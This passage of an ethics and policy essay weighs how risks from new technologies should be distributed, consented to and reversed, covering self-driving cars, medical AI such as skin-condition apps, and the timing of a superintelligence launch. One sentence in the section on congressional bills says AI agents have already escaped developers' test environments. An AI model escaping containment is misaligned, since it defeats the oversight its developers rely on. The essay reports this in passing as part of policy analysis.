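| Smallest individual complaint, ex post | Allowed if numbers can break a tie | Allowed if numbers can break a tie | Allowed if numbers can break a tie |
| No group's risk may rise | Rejected | Rejected | Allowed |

Frick's method compares individuals, so it does not matter that there are four times as many car users as pedestrians. Car A lowers each car user's risk by 5 in 100,000 and raises each pedestrian's by 2, so a car user would have a stronger complaint if the city refused it than a pedestrian would if the city allowed it. Car B raises each pedestrian's risk by 8, which is more than any car user gains, so under Frick's method the city should refuse it even though it would save 24 lives a year.

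Choosing Car C over Car A protects pedestrians but leads to six more deaths a year, because ten more car users die and four fewer pedestrians do. Frick's method still favours Car C, since each pedestrian would lose more from Car A than each car user would lose from Car C. Under the ex post view, there are deaths on both sides whichever car the city picks. If the number of deaths then breaks the tie, Car A is the best choice, as it is for someone who cares only about total deaths.

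In its 2020 report, the European Commission's expert group chose the strictest of these tests, under which no category of road user may face more harm. According to Koopman and Widen, the group also wanted the cars to reduce existing inequalities in risk. In 2022 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended avoiding transfers of risk to vulnerable groups.

The European rule is attractive when engineers can build a car like Car C, because the city gives up only a small part of the benefit. If Car A is the only one available, rejecting it means 36 more deaths a year. Koopman and Widen quote an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Goodall suggests this may not be acceptable. But a regulator who refuses such cars has to justify 900 more deaths overall, and most of the people who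 die as a result will not have agreed to that risk either.

Applying the rule also depends on what counts as a category. Waymo's cars appear to meet it for broad groups, because their rates of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are all far below those of human drivers. Koopman and Widen's list of possible groups is much longer and includes road workers, people with disabilities, people with darker skin and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing. With so many groups, some may appear worse off by chance. Suppose there are 20 groups, each with four expected deaths under human drivers, and automated cars halve the risk to every group. There is still about a two-in-three chance that at least one group will have five or more deaths and so appear worse off. A regulator would need evidence of a real increase in risk, such as a known fault, as well as a death count.

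### Should the passenger carry the risk?

These tests treat car users and pedestrians alike, apart from the size of their gains and losses. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Kauppinen argues that it also matters who created the danger.

In one of Kauppinen's examples, three men race home from a party and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver cannot stop, and can avoid them only by steering onto the pavement, where a man is walking back to work. Kauppinen believes the driver should not swerve, although staying on course endangers three people instead of one. The three are responsible for the situation, so the harm should not fall on someone who did nothing to cause it. If a misleading sign had instead sent three marathon runners onto an open road, they would not be responsible, and he thinks the driver should then endanger as few people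 as possible.

He applies this to Jerry, whose well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control through no fault of his. It can either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or take Jerry into a ravine. Unless staying at home would have been an unreasonable sacrifice, Jerry is responsible to a small degree for choosing to travel in a heavy machine that he knew could endanger others. Janey is not responsible at all. A human driver in Jerry's place might be allowed to save himself, but the programmer is a third party with no special duty to Jerry. So the programmer should make the car direct more of the risk towards him.

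Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would object that Jerry did nothing different from every other user and was just unlucky. Kauppinen agrees that Jerry is not to blame, but he thinks the question is who should bear a harm that has to fall on someone, and Jerry's choice is a reason for it to fall on him. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also want users to pay for the harm their cars cause, through a tax or compulsory insurance, but Kauppinen would have them bear the physical danger too.

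The German commission's principles do not settle Jerry's case. Rule 9 protects Janey, but under section 1.7 of the report, a car's user has no duty to sacrifice their own life for others.

Kauppinen's argument is convincing when the passenger could easily have stayed at home, but weaker when the passenger is blind and has no other way to reach a hospital. It is also a little harsh on someone who has given up driving for a robotaxi, since that person has probably made the streets safer for people like Janey. The principle would matter more for ordinary design choices than for ravine cases, which few cars will ever face. For example, it would favour Car C over Car A, and braking early for a pedestrian even if that increased the chance of a rear-end collision.

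People can often tell a reckless pedestrian from an unlucky one at a glance, but he thinks automated cars will be unable to do so in the near future. He considers this a reason to restrict the cars where they meet many people, to be weighed against the reduction in overall risk. But that reason would rarely be strong enough against a reduction like Waymo's, which is 93% for injury crashes involving pedestrians. Fairer decisions in the few remaining crashes could hardly make up for the many additional injuries that would result from restricting the cars.

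### Patients missing from the data

In medicine, an AI system often poses a greater risk to one group because its developers had too little data about that group. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) discusses DermAssist, a Google app that helps people identify skin conditions from photographs. Only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train its underlying model came from people with the darkest of six skin types. Google tested the model's accuracy on 4,146 samples, only one of which came from that group. The model covered 26 conditions, so it had no examples of many of them on the darkest skin.

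Google said it had gathered more data before launching the app in Europe in 2021. But it had published nothing about how well the app worked in real use, so Vandersluis and Savulescu could not tell whether it helped or harmed people with dark skin.

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) found that systems that read chest X-rays missed disease more often in under-served groups, even though the developers' methods had seemed sound. It also points out that a system cannot equalise every kind of error between groups with different rates of disease unless it makes no errors.

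A test that misses 10% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people can be far less useful for one group than for another, even though its error rates are the same for both. In a group of 10,000 people where 300 have cancer, the test would flag 270 of them and 970 healthy people, so 22% of its warnings would be correct. In a group of the same size where only 10 people have cancer, it would flag 9 of them and 999 healthy people, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct. *Underdiagnosis bias* gives priority to missed disease, which is reasonable when a missed case can be fatal.

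When a system works well for most patients and badly for a minority, its developers can release it to everyone, hold it back until it works for everyone, or release it only for the groups it serves well. Vandersluis and Savulescu call the last option selective deployment. Their less controversial example is a University of Cambridge model that predicts how women with breast cancer will respond to different treatments. The researchers built it with data from almost a million women and did not offer it for men, who have about one case for every hundred in women. Men lost nothing they already had, and a model based on very few male patients might have led to the wrong treatment. Delaying the model for everyone would have denied women the benefit and would not have helped men.

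Vandersluis and Savulescu report that the United States has about 30 light-skinned patients with melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, for every dark-skinned one. Suppose doctors find 80% of melanomas in both groups, while an app finds 90% in light-skinned patients and 50% in dark-skinned ones. Among 3,000 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned patients with the disease, releasing the app to everyone would find 300 more cancers in the larger group and 30 fewer in the smaller. The risk balance is positive by 270 cancers, but that total hides the harm to the minority. Releasing the app only for light-skinned patients would find the 300 extra cancers without missing the 30, so it is better even for someone who cares only about the total.

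The dispute is therefore between deploying the app only for light-skinned patients and delaying it for everyone. In the example, selective deployment harms nobody, but it creates a gap of ten percentage points between groups that doctors had served equally well. In reality, dark-skinned patients already have worse outcomes, and data on them is missing partly because they have had less access to health care and have good historical reasons to distrust medical research. Selective deployment would therefore add to an existing injustice.

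Vandersluis and Savulescu think selective deployment, which would withhold the app from dark-skinned patients, is justified if the app would do them more harm than good, because withholding it from everyone would lead to deaths without providing the missing knowledge. They add that developers should tell patients about the gap, that the excluded groups should get additional services, and that the data should be collected urgently, with regulation and public money if necessary. If the app gave dark-skinned patients more false alarms but helped them overall, they would offer it to everyone and publish its accuracy for each group. They also doubt that a company as rich as Google can blame unrepresentative data on a lack of money.

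*Generalization*, a paper on AI tools for patients, describes the same three options with more concern for who gets left out. It distinguishes excluding people for biological reasons, such as hormonal differences, from excluding them because of social categories, which could consistently shut out people whom medicine has already neglected. Skin colour is hard to classify this way because pigment changes how a melanoma looks, but the shortage of photographs also has social causes.

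Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025), in *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, accept that releasing a biased tool can harm people and that withholding it can too, and note that collecting better data may take years or even decades. Their preferred answer is to raise the standard of care for the group the tool serves badly. A hospital might do this by giving those patients some of the specialists' time that AI saves elsewhere. (Vandersluis, Abdulrahman and Trengove all have affiliations with the drug company GSK, which has its own AI division.)

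If the excluded patients get that extra time, they could end up better off than before the app arrived, but the time may go unfunded. Once a company can sell its product to 97% of the market, it has little commercial reason to collect data from the other 3%, and a temporary exclusion can easily last for decades. Selective deployment is much easier to defend when a regulator makes the licence depend on a deadline for closing the gap.

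### The old, the young and superintelligence

Averages can also hide conflicts between age groups. Bostrom acknowledges that the best time to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor should generally want it sooner, because they are likely to die before a later launch or have less to lose if an early one fails. People who are young, healthy and comfortable can wait until it is safer.

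His simple timing model shows how large the conflict could be. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone who can expect to live ten more years would do best if developers launched almost at once. Someone who can expect to live 60 more years would prefer to wait about 13 years, until the risk had fallen to about 13%. By then, there would be a 73% chance that the older person had died.

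The model probably understates the conflict, because it treats each person's risk of death as constant. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate, about 0.07% a year, that Bostrom assumes for everybody after a successful launch. For that person, a launch with a 1% risk of killing everyone is as dangerous as 14 years of ordinary life. For an 80-year-old with a 5% annual risk of death, it is as dangerous as ten weeks of ordinary life. A rule against raising any group's risk would block the launch to protect the young, even if the launch greatly improved the prospects of the old.

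Bostrom argues that fairness favours the old, sick and poor, because on a prioritarian view a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. These groups are worse off and gain from an earlier launch, so giving their interests more weight makes the best launch date earlier. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest.

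The result depends on how one decides whether an old person is worse off than a young one:

| What makes someone worse off | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|
| Having few years left | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | Pulls towards later |
| Having a short life in total | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Dying before about 70, with later years adding little | Significantly later |

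Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a drug that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He does not think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less so far. He also rejects the idea that a life is roughly complete at 70. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, so they clearly valued the time they had left.

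That study is good evidence that life after 70 is worth living, but it does not show that an 80-year-old's claim to another decade is as strong as a child's claim to reach adulthood. Many people who want to live past 80 would still save the child first.

A bigger problem with the argument from priority is that Bostrom mostly judges who is worse off by how their lives would go without superintelligence. If an early launch fails, the worst-off will be children. A 10-year-old killed by it has lived only 10 years, while an 80-year-old who dies waiting for a safer launch has lived at least 80. Someone who gives priority to whoever ends up with least could therefore want a later launch, especially if the risk is high. This is the disagreement between ex ante and ex post views again, with a very different effect on the launch date.

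The claim that the poor would gain also depends on the benefits reaching them. Bostrom notes that the country leading the development of general AI might benefit more than others, but leaves that question out of his paper. People in poor countries would face the full risk of an early launch even if rejuvenation treatments reached them decades later than people in rich countries.

### A 97% risk to everyone, or death for 97%

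In Bostrom's most basic model, launching is better than never launching at any risk of catastrophe below 97%. One reader compared this with killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, and the reader's arithmetic was right. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe can be read as the expected fraction of people who die. If a lottery chose the survivors, each person would have a 3% chance of a very long life in either case.

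Adding discounting or risk aversion to the model does not change this comparison. Any method that values each person's prospects separately and then adds up those values must give the two cases the same total value. This includes methods that give priority to the worse off, if they value prospects in that way.

But the addition leaves out moral differences. In the lottery, somebody kills about 8 billion people so that 250 million can benefit. When everyone shares the same gamble, either all survive the launch or none do, so no group lives at another's expense. The German commission's ban on offsetting lives clearly rules out the lottery, but it is less clear that it applies to the gamble. Bostrom made a similar point in reply, that a lottery gives people equal chances but radically unequal outcomes.

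He also suggested that going out and killing people may differ from allowing technology to advance. This argument is less persuasive, because a developer who launches a system they believe has a 97% chance of killing everyone has done much more than allow technology to advance.

The other important difference is that the lottery would leave 250 million survivors who could have children and rebuild, while a failed launch would leave nobody. Bostrom's models leave this out because they count only people alive now. In the reader's view, even slight concern for future generations made the gamble worse than a massacre that almost everyone would condemn.

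The reader applied the same reasoning to the lower risks in Bostrom's later models. At a risk of 19%, the matching lottery would kill about 1.6 billion people to give the rest very long lives. Nearly everyone would refuse to carry it out, but much of what makes it monstrous is that it kills some people for the benefit of others, which is not true of a shared gamble. The comparison therefore shows that equal life expectancy is not enough to make two policies morally equal, but it does not prove that a 19% risk is as wrong as killing 1.6 billion people. Anyone who cares whether humanity continues also has a reason to demand a lower risk than Bostrom's formulas require.

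## Whether people must agree to the risk

A regulator could distribute the risks of a new technology fairly and still impose them on people who had no say. Agreement to a risk can take several forms. A person gives actual consent by accepting the risk, as a passenger does by ordering a robotaxi. People who were not asked may still be able to refuse, for example by telling a hospital not to use AI in their care. Consent is hypothetical if a reasonable person would agree to the risk when asked. A public body, such as a parliament or a licensing authority, can authorise a risk on everyone's behalf.

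### Why nobody can have a veto over traffic

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions. But if every exposed person had to consent, anyone in a town could forbid everyone else to drive there or stop their neighbours from heating their homes with coal. Hansson calls this "a society of stalemates" in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004).

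One way to avoid requiring consent to every risk is to ignore risks below some small probability. Hansson cites Robert Nozick's objection that a theory of rights that forbids stealing even a penny has no principled basis for such a threshold.

Hypothetical consent gives nobody a veto, but philosophers disagree about what reasonable people would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two answers, both of which imagine people choosing a social order before they know their place in it. John Rawls thought they would choose the order that made the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought they would assume they had an equal chance of being anyone and choose the order with the best average outcome.

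These answers conflict over Car A in the invented city, which cuts the annual risk of death for car users from 10 in 100,000 to 5 but raises it for pedestrians from 10 to 12. Since 80% of residents use cars, the average risk falls to 6.4, and someone who reasoned like Harsanyi would accept the car. Someone who applied Rawls's rule to this risk alone would refuse it, because the worst position gets worse. Hansson adds that if people agree only because they all use the same rule for uncertain choices, their consent adds nothing to the rule.

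He therefore asks when someone may override the right not to be exposed to risk, and works through five possible rules.

| You may expose a person to a risk only if... | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit to somebody outweighs it | You could endanger one person for another's gain |
| a greater benefit to that person outweighs it | This would stop all car traffic and almost all technology |
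| that person benefits more than they lose, either directly or through a system in which several people bear the same risk | Drivers can exchange risks with each other, but neighbours of two different factories cannot |
| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage | One class could do all the dangerous work and gain almost nothing |
| it belongs to an equitable system of that kind | Somebody still has to define "equitable" |

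Hansson provisionally accepts the last rule. It does not require anyone to agree to a risk, but it is stricter than a positive risk balance because the person imposing the risk must justify it to each individual. It may be too lenient in one respect, however, because a pedestrian could benefit from a fair transport system as a whole and still be hit by a car with a fault that engineers could easily have fixed.

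### Passengers and pedestrians

Robotaxi passengers can decide whether the ride is worth the risk. *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* argues that others should respect such a decision if the person understands the risk, but that imposing a hazard on people without their knowledge or consent is generally wrong. Pedestrians can avoid robotaxis only by staying away from the streets where the cars drive.

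However, pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, so their lack of consent is no reason to prefer a human driver to a safer robotaxi. Waymo's cars have 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do, which means that even pedestrians who never take a robotaxi benefit when one replaces a human driver. Extra trips would add some risk, but at that rate each mile of human driving that Waymo replaced would offset the risk from more than ten additional robotaxi miles.

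The objection is stronger when the car's safety is uncertain or when the car endangers pedestrians in a new way. In those cases, public authorisation can partly stand in for consent. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted official licensing and monitoring, and held that the public is entitled to know how new technologies are deployed. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, so no federal official has to approve a car on pedestrians' behalf before it goes on the road.

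It also matters which public body decides. Koopman and Widen ask whether higher levels of government should be able to stop towns from restricting automated vehicles in response to local hazards, such as by banning tests in active school zones. A national or state majority might accept a risk that falls mostly on a few neighbourhoods. Giving every neighbourhood a veto would bring back Hansson's stalemate. But a town could have a say over particular streets and hours without being able to block the technology altogether.

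### Is early deployment an experiment?

Medical researchers normally need consent even when they expect a treatment to help. After the Nazi experiments, the Nuremberg Code declared that "the voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts. If companies put self-driving cars on public roads partly to learn how to make them safer, other road users resemble research subjects.

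Software companies often test unfinished products on customers, but Patrick Lin points out in an Entrepreneur article that testing automated cars on public roads affects more people than their users. Koopman and Widen similarly criticize Tesla for using retail customers as "beta testers" for immature automation. Those customers at least chose to use the feature, unlike the other drivers around them.

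Deploying immature cars also transfers risk from later road users to today's, who have not been asked to accept it. Koopman and Widen describe this transfer as ethically controversial, citing Widen's *Automated Vehicles, Moral Hazards & The "AV Problem"* (2023).

Collecting data does not by itself turn deployment into an experiment, though. Engineers made airbags safer by studying injuries in real crashes, and most people would call that responsible monitoring. If a self-driving car is already safer than the drivers it replaces, bystanders benefit now, and the data are a by-product. If it is more dangerous, the main reason to have it on the road is what engineers will learn, and deployment looks much more like research without consent.

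Many new systems fall between these cases, because their developers expect them to be safer but cannot yet prove it. One possible model is the American rules for emergency medicine, which allow some trials on patients who cannot consent, such as people in cardiac arrest. Existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, the patients must stand to benefit directly, and the researchers must consult the community and publish their plans in advance. A city could set similar conditions for a company with an unproven self-driving car. A car expected to be more dangerous than human drivers would not meet the requirement of direct benefit.

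Slotkin's essay on driverless cars, quoted by Schneier in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, draws a different medical comparison, to trials that researchers end early because the treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. The comparison supports making safer cars widely available once the evidence is strong. It does not justify using the cars while that evidence is being gathered, because patients in such a trial have normally agreed to take part.

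### Telling patients about AI

Doctors usually see patients one at a time, so they could ask each of them about AI. Many ethicists think doctors should at least disclose its use. Hatherley (2024) disagrees in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*. His argument covers systems that advise clinicians and do not change after approval, so it does not apply to AI that acts alone, such as Doctronic's.

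One argument for disclosure is that medical AI has its own risks. It may perform worse in a new hospital or for some ethnic groups, and doctors may trust it too readily. Hatherley replies that hospitals should test, restrict or withdraw unreliable systems instead of asking patients to accept their faults. Otherwise, disclosure could become a way for hospitals and developers to avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. He also sees a double standard, because nobody requires doctors to disclose their own biases.

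Supporters of disclosure also argue that the use of AI is material information, meaning it could reasonably affect a patient's decision, because many patients might refuse care if they knew about it. Hatherley answers that patients' preferences cannot settle what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might want to know whether their doctor is gay, but that would not oblige the doctor to tell them. He adds that doctors draw on half-remembered lectures and their last 30 patients without disclosing these influences, a comparison he takes from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen.

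That comparison is less convincing when a system's accuracy depends on who the patient is. A patient with very dark skin would have good reason to ask whether their doctor was relying on a model like the one behind Google's skin app. Hatherley could rightly reply that the doctor should not use the model for that patient at all, but disclosure would give the patient a chance to catch the mistake if the doctor did.

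Another argument is that an AI system's recommendations may not fit the patient's own values. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, prioritized longer life over quality of life, and some patients would choose the opposite. Hatherley thinks a doctor who understands the system's priorities can discuss the options properly without mentioning the software. That may be enough if the doctor is careful, but a hurried doctor might present the system's recommendation as the only sensible choice.

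Hatherley argues persuasively that disclosure cannot make a bad system acceptable. He gives less reason for doctors to keep quiet about a good one. He claims only that a doctor who fails to mention the AI has not necessarily done anything wrong, and he does not deny that telling patients might be wise.

### A right to refuse

Patients cannot refuse AI unless they know it is being used. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have proposed a right to refuse, which Hatherley divides into two versions. The weak version lets patients refuse diagnosis and treatment planning done entirely by AI. The strong version lets them refuse any use of AI in these tasks, even when a doctor makes the final decision.

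Ploug and Holm base the strong version on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the fear that AI will come to control key institutions. Hatherley objects that this would let patients refuse far too much. People have long had rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers influence which treatment patients get, but patients have no general right to be treated outside it. Hospitals would also struggle to keep offering AI-free alternatives once AI is built into X-ray and MRI machines. Ploug and Holm suggest that patients could then demand less AI instead of none, but Hatherley thinks this would undermine the reason for having the right.

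The weak version is easier to defend. Medicine already allows competent adults to refuse treatment that would help them, so patients who refuse AI do not have to prove that it is worse than a doctor. But refusing an operation takes nothing from other patients, while keeping doctors available as an alternative to AI uses money and time that could treat somebody else. If Emanuel and colleagues are right that AI will soon do better alone, hospitals may be increasingly unwilling to spend that money and time.

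A right to refuse is also worth little to someone with no other source of care. Patients who object to the AI in Utah's pilot can see their own doctor instead, but many adults in the state do not have one.

The law mostly requires notice, and only in some places. Since September 2025, Texas has required health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. California requires a disclaimer on clinical messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. The European Union's data protection law comes closer to the weak right to refuse because, with some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

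### When the safer choice becomes compulsory

People usually make the net-benefit argument to defend allowing a new technology, but it can also support banning the old one. Bhargava and Berkey argue in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* that driving by hand could become as wrong as driving drunk once automated cars are as easy to obtain as ordinary ones, cost about as much, serve people's purposes as well and put others at less risk.

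Bhargava and Berkey's main premise is that people should not do something in a way that is significantly more dangerous to others than an equally good alternative. Drunk drivers break this rule because they could have driven sober. Today's sober drivers have no equally good alternative, so Bhargava and Berkey accept for the sake of argument that ordinary driving is permissible now. If their conditions were met, they would also support a ban on making and selling new conventional cars, by analogy with compulsory vaccination.

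Current robotaxis do not meet the conditions of Bhargava and Berkey's argument, which is about cars that can drive anywhere without human attention. Waymo sells rides in limited areas. But the argument could apply to a fairly small improvement in safety, because Bhargava and Berkey would count even 5% or 10% more risk to others as significant.

With a margin that small, some drivers could have to switch to something more dangerous. Suppose automated cars are 10% safer than average, and a careful driver has half the average risk of hurting someone. If that driver has to switch, the risk to others from those trips rises by 80%. If automated cars were 82% safer than average, the same switch would cut the risk by 64%. Since a ban on sales cannot easily exempt careful drivers, the case for a ban requires a safety margin much larger than 10%.

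The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving opposed making automated driving mandatory. It argued that people's freedom includes the freedom not to use a technology, that the general gain in safety cannot by itself justify a mandate, and that there is "no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom". It also counted the enjoyment of driving among the things people would lose.

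That is a good answer to a government that wants to protect drivers from themselves, but it is weaker when the danger falls on other people. The Commission's examples of unreasonable choices that people should be free to make include a more aggressive driving style, which pedestrians have not agreed to either. Speed limits and drink-driving laws already restrict drivers' freedom for the sake of others.

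The Commission also used compulsory vaccination to defend programming cars to minimise the number of victims. Bhargava and Berkey use the same example to defend a ban on human driving, so the Commission needs to explain why it supports one policy and not the other. It could argue that losing the freedom to drive is a lasting restriction on daily life. It also worried that central control of traffic could lead to total surveillance. A government could try milder measures first, such as requiring automatic emergency braking in every new car.

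Drivers could lose the choice to drive themselves even without a ban. Rule 6 also warns against making automated systems practically inescapable, and the Commission noted that apparently voluntary insurance schemes that track driving can put similar pressure on people. If insurers charged enough for driving by hand, only rich people could afford it.

### Nobody can opt out of general AI

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas Häggström thinks Sam Altman has asked few or none of the world's eight billion people whether OpenAI may risk their lives by releasing more advanced AI.

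Häggström accepts that individual consent cannot work, since giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit the technology. He instead wants democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In his later criticism of Bostrom, Häggström asked for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery is weakest on consent. Each heart patient can accept or refuse the operation, but a developer who launches superintelligence makes that decision for everyone. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient without permission, even if certain that the operation would lengthen the patient's life. Surgeons may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because they cannot ask, but most of the people whom superintelligence would affect can be asked.

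Bostrom could reply that he uses the analogy to explain why a risk might be worth taking, not who may decide to take it. That is a fair reading of his models, which deal with life expectancy. But a developer who cited the analogy to defend a launch would need a separate argument that the developer has the authority to decide.

Hypothetical consent does not provide that authority, because reasonable people accept very different levels of risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he would accept at most a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he calls his Faust parameter. Häggström does not give a number for his own limit but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving all 35 of a series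 of 35 releases would be slightly below one half.

A public body can authorise such a risk without the public knowing. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three physicists studied the question and found ignition very unlikely, but recommended further work. The government went ahead in secret, so the public had no chance to object.

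### What the public and Congress have said

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Fast, unregulated development had the support of 5%.

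The 64% combines people who might agree later with people who never would. The institute campaigns on this issue, and a survey of Americans doesn't show what people elsewhere think. Still, requiring proof of safety is very different from accepting a 19% risk of catastrophe, the level at which developers would launch in Bostrom's simplest worked example. Anyone who claims that the public would consent to such a launch needs evidence to counter the survey.

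No law yet gives Americans this kind of say. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes two milder proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026.

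Approval before release could come too late for the most dangerous systems, because AI agents have already got out of developers' test environments. Approval by Congress would give a launch more legitimacy than a company's own decision, but Congress represents only about 4% of the people who would bear the risk, and those in other countries would have no vote.

### Did anyone consent to delay?

Supporters of faster development can reply that people dying of untreated disease did not consent to delay either. If everyone a launch endangers must agree to it, the same requirement might seem to apply to a ban and everyone who would die because of it.

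One answer is that withholding a benefit is not the same as imposing a risk. Hansson distinguishes between taking, running and imposing risks, and points out that risking your own life to earn a fortune is morally different from risking someone else's. A company does not make anyone ill by never developing a cure, but it does expose people who might otherwise have been safe if it releases a dangerous system.

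The distinction is less clear when a government intervenes. A regulator that forbids a treatment a company is willing to offer and a patient is willing to take has prevented a rescue, rather than just failing to help, a bit like someone who holds back a lifeguard. The patient can fairly demand a good reason, especially if the treatment endangers nobody else.

The distinction between imposing a risk and withholding a benefit hardly helps either side in the case of cars. A regulator who keeps a safer robotaxi off the road leaves pedestrians exposed to human drivers, whom the state has also licensed. Other people impose a risk on pedestrians either way, so the regulator cannot claim to have merely withheld a benefit.

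General AI is different because most of the deaths that supporters hope to prevent come from disease and ageing, which nobody imposes, whereas a launch would also endanger people who do not want it. A dying patient may have a strong claim to try an experimental drug, but the patient's consent would not be enough if the drug might also kill other people.

Delaying a launch would still harm some people, and they should have as much say as those who fear the launch. Both groups could at least take part in a vote, whereas a developer who launches without one decides for them. Very sick people might still lose that vote, and they could reasonably ask the majority to fund other research into their diseases while they wait.

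## Whether the harm can be undone

A country can reverse a decision to delay a new technology, but it may be unable to undo a deployment, so waiting can be the better choice even when the risk balance is positive. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in 1974, in a paper about developing natural land. If a developer clears a forest and people later learn that it was worth more standing, they can't restore it, so it can be better to leave the forest alone until they know more.

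### When a positive balance is a reason to wait

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to admit a new system, looking two years ahead. There is an 80% chance that the system is sound and would save 100 lives a year, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault and would cause 300 extra deaths a year. On average it would save 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 lives a year, so it has a positive risk balance.

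Suppose a year of study would show for certain whether the fault exists. If deployment is permanent, deploying now saves 40 lives on average over the two years. Waiting saves nobody in the first year, but the regulator can then admit the system only if it is sound, which saves 0.8 × 100 = 80 lives on average in the second. Waiting gives up the 20 lives that deployment would save on average in the first year, but it avoids a one-in-five chance of losing 300 lives in the second, an average loss of 60.

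If the regulator can withdraw the system, starting at once is better. The first year saves 20 lives on average. The second saves 80 on average, because the regulator removes the system if the fault appears.

| Expected lives saved over two years | Deployment is permanent | Deployment can be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 40 | 100 |
| Wait a year while a study reveals any fault | 80 | 80 |
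| Wait a year and learn nothing | 20 | 20 |

Even when deployment is permanent, the option value of waiting can be too small to justify the delay. This system has a positive balance as long as the chance of a fault is below 25%, and waiting for the study is better only if that chance is above about 14%. At 10%, deploying now would save 120 lives on average and waiting would save 90.

The case for waiting rests on whether the decision can be reversed. A regulator can end a wait at any time, whereas a permanent deployment goes on killing people after everyone knows about the fault. Supporters of deployment can point out that deaths during the wait are irreversible too. If the system turns out to be sound, 100 people will have died during the year of study whom deployment would have saved. The table already counts these deaths.

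### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If this disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether it will happen, but each year without it makes people more confident that it won't.

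In a slightly simplified form, a sector should switch when

$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(d-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output from switching today, where $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the quality of the new and old technologies. On the right, $\mu\lambda$ is the current expected rate of disaster, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector would then be stuck. The bracket is what a stuck sector would lose, which is all the future output of the old technology plus any damage in excess of the new one's output. Damage is *d* times the sector's output, $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future. If every sector could switch back, $\eta$ would be zero and each sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better.

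In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, after an average of 20 years if it does. Half the sectors using the new technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The best plan takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every sector if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

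In this model, a technology that grows faster should spread more slowly. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster growth makes being stuck with it worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay hardly matters by comparison. By the formula, the slower-growing technology should be in about 29% of sectors after 30 years, and the faster-growing one in only about 14%.

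These long waits depend on the assumptions. One is that the two technologies start out equally good, so switching immediately gains nothing. When the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption, though adoption should still be gradual. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that quick adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

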